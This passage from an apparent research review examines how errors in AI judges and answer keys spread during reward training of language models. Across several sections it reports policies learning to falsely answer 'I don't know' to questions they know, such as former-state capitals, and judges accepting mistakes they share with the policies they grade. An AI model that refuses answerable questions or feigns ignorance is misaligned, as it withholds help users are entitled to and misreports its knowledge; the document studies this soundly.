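However, false accepts don't always spread when answers are long. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, with tests as the grader. Half the runs used about three tests per task, which let some wrong programs through every time they appeared, and the other half used about a hundred different tests. On new tasks, the models trained with the weak tests scored 0.2 points lower, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than about 0.75 points at 95% confidence. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests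 contained real bugs, so harmless disagreements between the tests can't alone explain the small gap.

Zhang used no KL penalty, and the share of falsely accepted programs still didn't grow during training, which shows that false accepts can stay limited without one. The untrained models already made the same errors. The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different, so perhaps none appeared often enough for the model to memorise it. Passing a weak test also depends on what a program does on a particular task, and a tidy layout doesn't help.

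### Would the result hold in larger training runs?

Yue and Vance trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short answers, using LoRA and a strong KL penalty. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, particular mistakes again didn't spread to other questions, except in one model that learned a form of reply. They didn't test longer answers or larger models.

A larger training run could make the model less likely to memorise single mistakes if few of its questions repeat. But it would also give the model more time to find patterns in what its judge accepts, and those patterns can spread between questions even if none repeat. Model size alone may not prevent this. Yang and colleagues found gains on new questions that were as large at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion, so rewards can change a large model's answers well beyond its training set.

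The KL penalty may matter most. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained with it changed 8–17% of their answers to new questions, far fewer than policies trained without it. When they removed the penalty and trained Llama with the lenient Qwen judge, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions fell from 75% to 39% in both runs. Two Qwen policies trained the same way improved by 1.4 points.

Removing the penalty can't fully explain Llama's fall. Llama lost only 2.8 points when it was trained without the penalty on an answer key that also accepted a random 35% of wrong answers. The judge's false accepts probably followed some pattern, but two runs are too few to identify it. In another run without the penalty, a small Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge had accepted it.

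## Does a judge's doubt about one kind of question spread?

Raising a judge's cut removes most of its false accepts but adds false rejects. A judge may make far more false rejects on one kind of question than on others, and that kind of question is called a blind spot. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a policy could learn a blind spot from about a dozen verdicts and then refuse new questions of the same kind, meaning that it said "I don't know" to questions it had answered correctly before training.

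### Capitals of former states

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 142 ask for a capital. Seventeen of these are about former states, such as the Roman Republic, and the untrained Llama got 12 of the 17 right. At the strict 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers.

To measure the effect on new questions, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day countries whose capitals weren't in the training questions. They finished the list and marked every commonly given capital as acceptable before they ran any model on it. The untrained Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day countries.

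After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama refused to answer 98% of the 187 questions about capitals of former states and 1% of those about present-day capitals. Before training, it had named Rome for the Roman Empire, Belgrade for Yugoslavia and Vienna for Austria-Hungary in all 32 samples. All six trained versions answered "I don't know" to these three questions but still gave Washington for the United States.

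Other judges had the same effect. The table gives results at the 35% cut, with the judges' acceptance rates for Llama's right answers.

| Judge | Accepts, former states | Accepts, present-day | Llama refuses, former | Llama refuses, present-day | Qwen policy refuses, former | Qwen policy refuses, present-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | 86% | 98% | 1% | 82% | 4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 14% | 91% | 94% | 6% | 64% | 5% |
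| Gemma-4-12B | 37% | 88% | 91% | 1% | 56% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16% | 54% | 89% | 5% | 53% | 5% |

Some of this loss would occur with any grader this strict. Yue and Vance trained comparison policies with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the policies abstain as much as the judges' policies did. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals and the Qwen policy 19%, compared with 2% and none with the plain answer key. So strictness alone could account for about half of Llama's loss, probably because the policy was less sure of these answers to begin with.

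The policies seem to have learned to refuse questions about the capital of anything that isn't a familiar present-day country, not just former states. In an earlier test on 249 present-day places, most of them little known, Llama refused to give 80% of the capitals it knew after training with the strict Qwen judge, compared with 63% after random rejections.

### Why a judge rejects an answer it knows

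The judge scored "Rome" at 0.96 for the Roman Republic and rejected it because the strict cutoff was 0.982, not because the judge lacked knowledge of Roman history.

If a share r of the answers is right, a grader that accepts a share A of all answers can accept at most A/r of the right ones, and must reject the rest:

forced share = max(0, 1 − A/r)

Taking the maximum with 0 sets the forced share to 0 for lenient graders, which accept enough answers to include all the right ones. On PopQA, 65% of the untrained Qwen policy's answers were right. At the 35% cut, where the grader accepts 35% of answers, the forced share is 1 − 0.35/0.65 = 0.46, so even a grader that knew every answer would have to reject 46% of the right ones.

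The Qwen judge rejected 47%. The extra percentage point comes from wrong answers that the judge accepted, since each one takes the place of a right answer. If the judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers, the total rises by f × (1 − r)/r, which here is 0.02 × 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.01.

Yue and Vance also tested whether the judge could answer the 1,500 TriviaQA questions itself, with nothing to look up. Among questions where it had rejected a right answer at the 35% cut, it answered correctly 81% of the time for those from the Qwen policy and 67% for those from Llama. Where it had accepted a right answer, the figures were 96% and 93%. The judge was therefore more likely to reject a right answer when it couldn't answer the question itself, but most of the right answers it rejected were to questions it could answer. These questions were general trivia, so the figures may differ for capitals.

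Showing the judge the correct answer doesn't fully solve the problem if the cut stays this strict. When Yue and Vance applied the 35% cut to the reference-guided Qwen judge, Llama's refusal rates for former-state and present-day capitals differed by 22 points more than after equally strict random rejections. The Qwen policy showed no such excess. With the same judge at its default cut, both policies kept almost all of the capitals.

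### Changing only twelve verdicts

The judges' policies might have refused these capitals for a reason unrelated to the twelve training answers. To test this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied a judge's rejections on the training questions, except for the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers, which they set by hand.

They did this at two levels of strictness. The strict list copied the Mistral judge at its 35% cut. The moderate list copied the Qwen judge at the cut where that judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does (0.798 for Llama). The table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals that each policy refused.

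| Rejected among the twelve | Llama, moderate | Llama, strict | Qwen policy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| Four | not tested | 85% | 41% |
| Eight | not tested | 91% | 81% |
| All twelve | 90% | 97% | 76% |

This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, even though they cover only 1.6% of the training questions. The moderate test gave the clearer result, with refusal rates of 0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs where the twelve answers were accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the three where they were rejected. In the strict test, one of the two Llama runs still lost 54% of the category with all twelve accepted, so a grader that rejects many answers elsewhere can also put a category at risk.

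The verdicts on similar questions also matter. A policy seems to stop answering one category but keep answering similar ones when the grader rejects answers in the first and accepts them in the others. Some of Yue and Vance's lists rejected whole kinds of question but no capital questions. The resulting policies abstained on about two thirds of all new questions but refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another list rejected as many answers as the Mistral judge but chose the questions by a hash. Llama trained with that list refused 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones, so the distinction between the two kinds largely disappeared.

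### Policies exaggerate their judge's doubts

A judge's partial preference for present-day capitals can become nearly absolute in a model trained on its grades. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

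Many of the answers the policies refused to give would have earned a reward. Yue and Vance used each judge, at the 35% cut, to score the untrained policies' answers to the new capital questions. The Llama policy refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals its own judge would have accepted, and the Qwen policy refused between 31% and 58%.

The reward for abstaining gives a partial explanation. Suppose a policy can recognise that a question is about a former state but can't predict which answers about former states the judge will accept. Under the OLMo judge, answering such a question earns 0.16 on average, well below the 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering a question about a present-day country earns 0.54, slightly more than abstaining. The policy therefore earns the most by abstaining on every question about a former state and answering every question about a present-day country,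 although the judge's verdicts are mixed on both.

This reasoning only loosely predicts how actual policies behave. At the moderate cut, the Qwen judge accepted 70% of Llama's right answers to questions about former states, yet Llama refused 42% of those questions after training. The Qwen policy's refusal rates for former states were mostly lower than its judges' rejection rates. Yue and Vance tested a rule based on expected reward alone, and it did not explain the differences between judges.

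### Why the usual measures miss the loss

A developer would have good reason to choose the moderate cut. With the Qwen or Mistral judge, Llama's true reward was about the same there as at the default cut (81–82 points compared with 82), and it gave only a third as many wrong answers. It abstained on about a quarter of new questions. From these figures, the developer could not tell that Llama was also refusing to answer 42% of the former-state capital questions with one judge and 38% with the other.

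Random rejections of similar strictness caused a loss of 4–5% of the category, so the pattern of the judges' verdicts matters even here. But the size of the loss with the judges is uncertain. Losses in individual runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%, and Llama lost only 3% and 7% with the Gemma and OLMo judges. The Qwen policy had too few runs at the equivalent cut to separate the judges' effect from ordinary variation.

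The problem doesn't show up in averages because a judge shifts refusals from one kind of question to another without adding to the total. Across all three datasets at the 35% cut, policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections.

A model can also lose a small category without much effect on its overall score. Llama knew only eleven former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions. Refusing all eleven lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the reward by 0.7. In the moderate test with the twelve verdicts, Llama abstained slightly less overall when it lost the category (6% of new questions) than when it kept it (8%). Its reward, scored by the answer key, was 2.6 points lower when it lost the category. That drop is larger than the eleven refusals can explain, but still easy to mistake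 for variation between runs. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting results by category, which would expose this kind of loss.

### The policy still knows the answers

Yue and Vance then prevented the trained policies from refusing, without any further training. Whenever a policy began to write "I don't know" or a similar phrase, they blocked the first token of that phrase and made the policy try again.

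Pooled over the four judges at the 35% cut, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and the Qwen policy did so for 90%. Most answers were the same as before training. The Ottoman Empire was an exception for policies trained with the Qwen judge. Two of the six Llama runs answered "Constantinople" again, and the other four named Edirne, an earlier Ottoman capital.

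Training had therefore changed the policies' willingness to answer much more than their knowledge. When they had to answer every new question, the policies trained on the strict Qwen judge's grades lost 1.8 points of accuracy. Their "I don't know" answers about Rome are thus false, even though the reward was meant to teach them to admit ignorance.

### Questions about countries

Yue and Vance found a similar loss on questions of the form "In what country is X?". In training, the judges had rejected 62% of the right answers to these questions that Llama was sure of (at least 31 of its 32 samples agreed). Five such questions also appeared in the ordinary test set, and the policies trained on the judges' grades refused about half of them.

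Five questions are too few to establish anything, so Yue and Vance ran the saved policies on 2,569 new PopQA questions. The table shows, for selected kinds of question, how often Llama refused to answer questions it had previously answered confidently and correctly.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Strict judges | Random rejections | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 85 | 83% | 42% | 3% |
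| Capital | 26 | 87% | 45% | 6% |
| Director | 27 | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Author | 41 | 55% | 58% | 2% |
| Genre | 22 | 74% | 89% | 0% |
| Occupation | 17 | 56% | 95% | 9% |

The Qwen policy refused 52% of the country answers it had been sure of, compared with 27% for the policy trained with random rejections and 4% for the one trained with the answer key. The bottom rows of the table show that the policies trained with the judges refused fewer answers about genres and occupations than those trained with random rejections.

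This category is less fragile than the capitals. At the moderate cut, Llama refused only about one percentage point more country answers than after random rejections, well within the margin of error. The fresh questions were also about much more obscure subjects than the training questions, which probably made the policies more likely to abstain in general.

The effect extends beyond the two categories. Yue and Vance compared pairs of judges on right answers that one judge rejected and the other accepted. In 43 of 44 pairs, the policy trained on the rejecting judge's grades refused new questions of this kind more often. Much of a policy's abstention still depends on its own uncertainty. Given one question that the trained policy would refuse and one it would answer, a classifier fitted to the untrained policy's internal activity and the judge's training verdicts identified the refused one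 93% of the time. A version without information about the judge did so 90% of the time.

### Which errors spread?

Yue and Vance's transfer ratios put false accepts and false rejects on the same scale, where 0 means that an error has no effect on new questions:

| Grader's error | Transfer ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 | −0.20 to 0.35 |
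| Rejects as many answers as a judge, on questions chosen by a hash | −0.05 | −0.18 to 0.19 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges don't | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Rejects right answers, as a strict judge | 0.17–0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 for the highest estimate |
| Rewards answering on questions where other judges don't | 0.23–0.35 | 0.09 to 0.40 and 0.17 to 0.55 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
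| Copies a strict judge's rejections | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.53 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Rejects right answers on eight recognisable kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 | 0.62 to 0.95 for the lower estimate |

The ratio is high where the policy can recognise the pattern from the question or its own answer, and close to zero where the researchers made the pattern undetectable. The ratio for a real judge's rejections is modest, even though nearly all the former-state capitals were lost to Llama, probably because the ratio averages over many rejections that don't follow such a clear pattern.

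The bottom row comes from a grader that rejected 80% of right answers on eight kinds of PopQA question and 20% on the others. Rejecting 80% of right answers to a kind of question raised refusals of new questions of that kind by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10. This roughly fits the reward for abstaining, since at a 50% rejection rate a model that is always right earns the same reward for answering as for saying "I don't know".

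The tendency to accept long wrong answers, a form of false accept, spread more than a typical judge's false rejects. Yue and Vance tested whether false rejects spread more than false accepts because false rejects are easier to predict, and found no reliable difference. But a judge's false rejects do tend to cluster on particular questions. At the 35% cut, its verdicts on different right answers to the same question agreed fairly closely (a correlation of 0.53), while its verdicts on different wrong answers agreed much less (0.22). A policy can recognise a kind of question it has seen before, but a verdict on one particular wrong answer is of little use to it on a new question.

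### Patterns before noise

Yue and Vance relate this result to an older finding about neural networks. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained to classify real images with networks trained on random labels or random inputs. Networks can memorise noise, but when the researchers trained a small network on real data 100 times, from different starting points and with one pass through the data each time, it got many of the same examples right in every run. This suggests that it quickly learned simple patterns those examples share. The runs overlapped much less on random data, and the time needed to fit random data grew much faster with the size of the dataset.

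*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same order of learning in a simple linear model. Correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates, and the model learns the true pattern. Later, the wrongly labelled examples dominate, and the model memorises their labels.

A judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared artificial label errors with those of human annotators, who tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. Networks fitted the human errors more easily. A judge that wrongly rejects the capitals of former states resembles these annotators more than it resembles a random grader, because its errors share a feature that the policy can learn. The tendency that protects a policy from scattered mistakes therefore doesn't protect it from consistent ones.

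The comparison is only an analogy, because these networks learned from labels, while Yue and Vance's policies learned from rewards for their own answers. But another result supports it. On TriviaQA, policies that saw 3,840 questions once each picked up about as much of the strict Qwen judge's rejection pattern as policies that saw 750 questions five times each. So a blind spot, unlike a memorised wrong answer, can form even if no question repeats.

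### Why an option to abstain matters

False rejects that followed a pattern did much less harm in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. When the grader rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as with a correct grader. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and the Qwen model got around this rule by answering in Chinese.

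A model in training can change the format or language of its answer, but not the question. Egashira and colleagues note that if a grader rejects every answer in one domain, the model has nothing to learn from and stops improving in that domain. *Checking the Checkers* similarly says that false rejects remove a learning signal without rewarding bad behaviour.

In Yue and Vance's training, the policy can also abstain, which earns more than a right answer that the judge rejects. This reward lets a developer teach a model to admit ignorance, but it also teaches the model to decline questions when the judge doubts the right answer.

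### False rejects from an answer key

Like an AI judge, an answer key can reject right answers. On NaturalQuestions-Open, Yue and Vance's answer key rejected 37–39% of the answers that their audit counted as right, compared with 4–13% on the other two datasets.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that string matching severely underestimates models' accuracy on the same collection of questions, mostly because models word right answers differently from the stored ones. Other questions have many right answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of naming three European cities, where two entirely different lists can both be correct.

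The answer key's false rejects covered all kinds of question, and the policies learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and its true reward fell from 61.1 before training to 59.8. Four of the six Qwen runs ended with a policy that answered "I don't know" to every question. The answer key marked the untrained Qwen policy right on only 26% of new questions, so answering every question would have earned about half as much reward as always abstaining.

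With refusals blocked, these four policies were right on 4% of new questions, and almost half of their attempts ended without an answer. Total collapse had damaged their ability to answer, whereas the loss of the capitals had not.

Llama's reward rose to 65.1 when a judge, rather than a string match, compared its responses with the same stored answers. The judge could recognise a right answer in different words, which the string match often couldn't, so the stored answers weren't the main problem.

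### Beyond short answers

Yue and Vance's evidence for lost categories comes from short-answer PopQA questions. The smaller models they trained picked up their judges' rejection patterns more weakly.

No one has tested whether blind spots spread in open-ended writing. Yue and Vance began to test this by having two untrained models answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, with the option to refuse. Two judges scored the responses. Their rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate on particular categories, so there was no blind spot for a policy to learn, and Yue and Vance didn't train a policy. In a long answer, a policy could also leave out only the claim its judge tends to reject. A blind spot might then appear as missing information, which would be harder to count than "I don't know".

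## What if the judge and the model share a mistake?

When a judge rejects correct answers the policy has learned, a developer can find the disagreement by comparing the two models' answers. If the models share a misconception, the policy states the falsehood confidently, the judge accepts it, and the comparison shows no disagreement.

Suppose both models treat Sydney as the capital of Australia. With Yue and Vance's rewards, the advantages are:

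| The policy's eight answers | Sydney | Canberra | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Sydney | 0 | none given | none given |
| 7 Sydney, 1 "I don't know" | +0.38 | none given | −2.65 |
| 7 Sydney, 1 Canberra | +0.38 | −2.65 | none given |
| 5 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 "I don't know" | +0.73 | −1.60 | −0.44 |

Training discourages every answer that differs from the shared mistake, including the right one. The mistake doesn't show up in the training log, because the model earns a high reward and answers consistently, just as it would for a fact it had learned well.

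### Strengthening an error and implanting one

A judge implants an error when it turns a wrong answer that the policy seldom gave into the policy's usual answer. Yue and Vance confirmed that the reward causes this change. They sorted one run's rare wrong answers by whether a different run's grader would have rewarded them. For Qwen, 10.0% of the answers that grader would have rewarded became final, compared with 9.6% of the rest.

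A judge strengthens an error when training makes the policy give its usual wrong answer more consistently. If the policy says "Sydney" 75% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 90% chance of containing at least one other answer for the judge to mark down. If it says "Sydney" 99% of the time, the chance is only 8%, so there is little left to strengthen. The errors most at risk are therefore those where the policy still sometimes gives a different answer.

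When training strengthens a shared mistake, the effect is hard to see in the results. Yue and Vance's count of memorised mistakes includes only wrong answers that replaced the policy's original answer, so it misses cases where the policy answers "Sydney" both before and after training. Accuracy doesn't change either. But the policy's samples become less varied, and a developer could have used that variety to tell that the answer was doubtful.

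### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
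|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. If a leaderboard's stored answer is wrong, two models that both chose the right option would also count as sharing an error.

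Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company on HELM as a judge, which marked an answer correct only if it matched the judge's own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they shared with those models. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

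CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the figure for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options:

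expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. In an invented example, two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence and each gets 80 right. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. Suppose both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. CAPA is 0.13 if they choose different wrong options on all ten, and 0.42 if they choose the same ones.

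Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 other models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA, their measure of similarity, then had the judges grade free-text answers to the same questions without a reference answer. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

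Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. The researchers point out that these are correlations, and that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

Later work has mostly found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *HalluScore* (2026) measured how often models state falsehoods in reply to the same questions, whether or not the falsehoods match. The overlap was 62% for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, 66% for two DeepSeek models and 67% for two versions of Grok 4, but GPT-5 had a more distinct pattern of errors. That doesn't necessarily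 contradict Goel and colleagues, because a model that makes few mistakes has fewer to share.

In Yue and Vance's data, the Qwen judge didn't noticeably favour the policy from its own family. At the ordinary cut on PopQA, it accepted 33% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers and 49% of the Llama policy's. The Mistral judge accepted 36% and 55%, and the Gemma judge 21% and 31%, so all three were more lenient with Llama in nearly the same proportion. The two Qwen models are from different generations, which may have reduced any favouritism.

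### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text, including its popular errors. TruthfulQA, the 2021 set of factual questions that Zhou used, tests for these errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treats the repetition of common human misconceptions as a separate category of model error.

A judge and a model can share a mistake even when both know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on 2,925 questions in which they had to choose the scientist who matched a full description. When the models saw only the candidates' names, 2.5% to 37% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models often made these mistakes even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.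 They seem to have followed a strong association, perhaps with a more famous name. A judge that has learned the same association could accept a wrong answer from the model it is grading, even if it knows every fact needed to reject it.

### Training on a model's own confidence

Some developers reward a policy for agreeing with itself instead of using a separate judge. The reward then depends entirely on the policy's own beliefs, including its misconceptions.

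The early experiment by Tian and colleagues compared preference labels based on a model's confidence with labels based on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia labels, a program checked what share of each response's claims the relevant article supported. The researchers trained policies on responses about 296 people and 150 medical conditions, then tested them on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per response.

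| Policy | Preference labels from | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | No preference training | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1 | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-1 | Llama-1's confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 | No preference training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2 | Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
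| Llama-2 | Llama-1's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The confidence scores always came from Llama-1, so only the Llama-1 policy was trained on its own confidence. In biographies, it dropped about three quarters of its wrong claims and almost a quarter of its right ones. In medical answers, it made more claims of both kinds, and the number of wrong ones rose from 6.3 to 6.9. The Wikipedia labels reduced wrong claims on both subjects without reducing the number of right claims Llama-1 made.

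Tian and colleagues scored the models with the same Wikipedia checker that had produced one set of labels, which may favour models trained on those labels. But human checkers also found that training Llama-1 on the Wikipedia labels raised the share of correct claims from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

The confidence labels may have worked better for biographies because a model that doesn't know someone's birthplace tends to guess a different town each time, while its medical misconceptions may be more consistent. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

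### A policy graded by its own vote

Yue and Vance tested the same idea with short answers and an option to abstain. They called the grader the student's own vote, and built it in three steps:

1. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each of the 750 training questions from the untrained policy.
2. They grouped answers that were the same or where one contained the other, and found the largest group.
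3. If that group had at least 20 answers, it became the question's answer key. Otherwise every answer earned 0, and only "I don't know" earned its usual 0.5.

Training then continued as usual, without using correct answers or a judge. Between 21% and 56% of the questions had no key, depending on the policy and the dataset. The grader needed 24,000 short samples in total, whereas a judge grades up to 30,720 answers in every run. The grader also stays fixed throughout training, unlike the verdicts in Zhou's self-grading experiment, so the policy can't raise its reward by writing more persuasive answers.

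Yue and Vance chose the threshold of 20 based on earlier runs, then used it for three new runs with each policy on each dataset. The table shows the true reward on new questions and the calibration point, which is the number of agreeing samples at which the policy's usual answer becomes right at least half the time.

| Policy | Questions | Untrained | Answer key | Own vote | Own vote minus key | Calibration point |
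|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | PopQA | 65.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 | −0.2 | 13 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 63.3 | 69.3 | 65.9 | −3.4 | 29 |
| Qwen | NaturalQuestions-Open | 50.7 | 55.1 | 57.7 | +2.6 | 23 |
| Llama | PopQA | 80.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | −0.7 | 8 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.5 | −0.5 | 16 |
| Llama | NaturalQuestions-Open | 61.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 | +1.1 | 14 |

On average, the model's own vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Treating the six combinations as a sample of all possible ones widens the interval to between 2.3 below and 1.9 above. The policies kept about nine in ten of the capitals of former states they had known, and none of the 18 runs ended with a policy that refused everything. On the 2,569 new PopQA questions about more obscure subjects, the own vote scored 49.5 points with Qwen, compared with 50.0 for the answer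 key, and 50.0 with Llama, compared with 48.6.

The average slightly overstates how well the own vote did. Both of the own vote's wins are on NaturalQuestions-Open, where the answer key rejected more than a third of the right answers. On the other two datasets, it was 1.2 points behind on average, mostly because of Qwen on TriviaQA. Better graders did better than either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 2.0 points more than the own vote, and the judge that saw the correct answer scored 3.1 more.

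### Why Qwen fell short on TriviaQA

On TriviaQA, Qwen's samples agreed on wrong answers so often that a threshold of 20 out of 32 was too low. Its most common answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 samples agreed. When 20 to 25 agreed, that answer was right 47% of the time, so grading by Qwen's own vote rewarded many answers that were more likely to be wrong than right.

This seems to have caused most of its harm indirectly. An answer that is right 47% of the time scores 0.47 on average, only slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". If the untrained Qwen abstained whenever fewer than 20 of its samples agreed, it would abstain on 29% of new questions and score 71.0 points, more than the policy trained on the answer key. The policy trained on the vote abstained on only 12% and answered 28% wrongly, so it must have learned to answer many questions on which its samples disagreed.

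A stricter threshold fixed the problem in two earlier runs, where Qwen needed 27 agreeing samples on TriviaQA and scored 0.4 points above the answer key. Yue and Vance tried 20 combinations of policy, dataset and threshold in all. In the 11 with thresholds from two samples below the calibration point to twelve above it, the own vote was never more than 0.9 points behind the key. In the other nine, it was 3.0 points behind on average. They found this range in these same runs, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

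Setting the threshold as high as possible isn't a safe alternative. When all 32 samples had to agree, the Qwen policy refused to name 24% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 59%.

The method still needs some labelled questions to find the calibration point. With 100 of them, the estimate for Qwen on TriviaQA was 25, ranging from 15 to 31 depending on which questions Yue and Vance drew. A judge couldn't replace those labels. The Qwen judge accepted 77% of the Qwen policy's TriviaQA answers just above the threshold, although only 47% were right. Even if it accepted every right answer, it also accepted at least 57% of the wrong ones (30 of every 53). The two models may share those mistakes, or the judge may have been generally lenient.

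### What happens to confident errors?

Yue and Vance took new questions on which an untrained policy was confidently wrong (at least 20 of 32 samples agreed on a wrong answer) and recorded whether the trained policy answered correctly, said "I don't know", or still answered wrongly. The table also shows how many confident right answers the trained policy replaced with "I don't know". The numbers in brackets show what the results would be if the untrained policy abstained as often as the trained one, starting with the questions on which its samples agreed least.

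| Grader | Errors corrected | Errors dropped | Errors still wrong | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 5% | 45% (26%) | 50% | 22% (16%) |
| Judge shown the correct answer | 6% | 44% (7%) | 50% | 13% (2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6% | 24% (0%) | 70% | 6% (0%) |
| OLMo judge, default cut | 7% | 19% (0%) | 74% | 4% (0%) |
| Own vote | 3% | 32% (7%) | 66% | 12% (4%) |

With the lenient OLMo judge left out, the policies dropped 24–45% of their confident errors. But they had about six times as many confident right answers, so dropping even a small share of those meant losing many right answers. For every 100 confident errors, the policy trained with the answer key dropped 19 more errors than the untrained policy would have, along with about 36 more right answers. The policy trained with its own vote dropped 25 more errors and 48 more right answers. The policies made up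 some of the loss by answering more of the questions on which their samples had disagreed.

The model's own vote rewards every confident error that comes up in training, yet the policy trained with it still dropped a third of such errors on new questions. The grader can't have caused this by recognizing the errors. Yue and Vance attribute it to training in general, which made the policies abstain on some questions they had answered confidently before, whether correctly or not.

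These results suggest that self-agreement can teach a model when to abstain about as well as an answer key can, if the threshold suits the model. They also show why self-agreement can't correct a confident error. If 24 of 32 sampled answers are "Sydney", then "Sydney" is treated as correct, and the policy gets no reward for answering "Canberra", whereas an answer key would reward "Canberra" whenever the policy produced it.

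That advantage hardly mattered on new questions here, because the policies corrected only 5–6% of their confident errors even when their graders had the correct answers. It could matter more in longer training like Yang and colleagues', where a policy trained on its own vote would probably miss most of the gains on new questions.

### When agreement stops being informative

A vote among the policy's own samples depends on those samples disagreeing when the policy is wrong, and some models' samples rarely do. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. The 53 participants in a graduate course had sampled these answers, drawing 50 per question in each run. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four-option questions.

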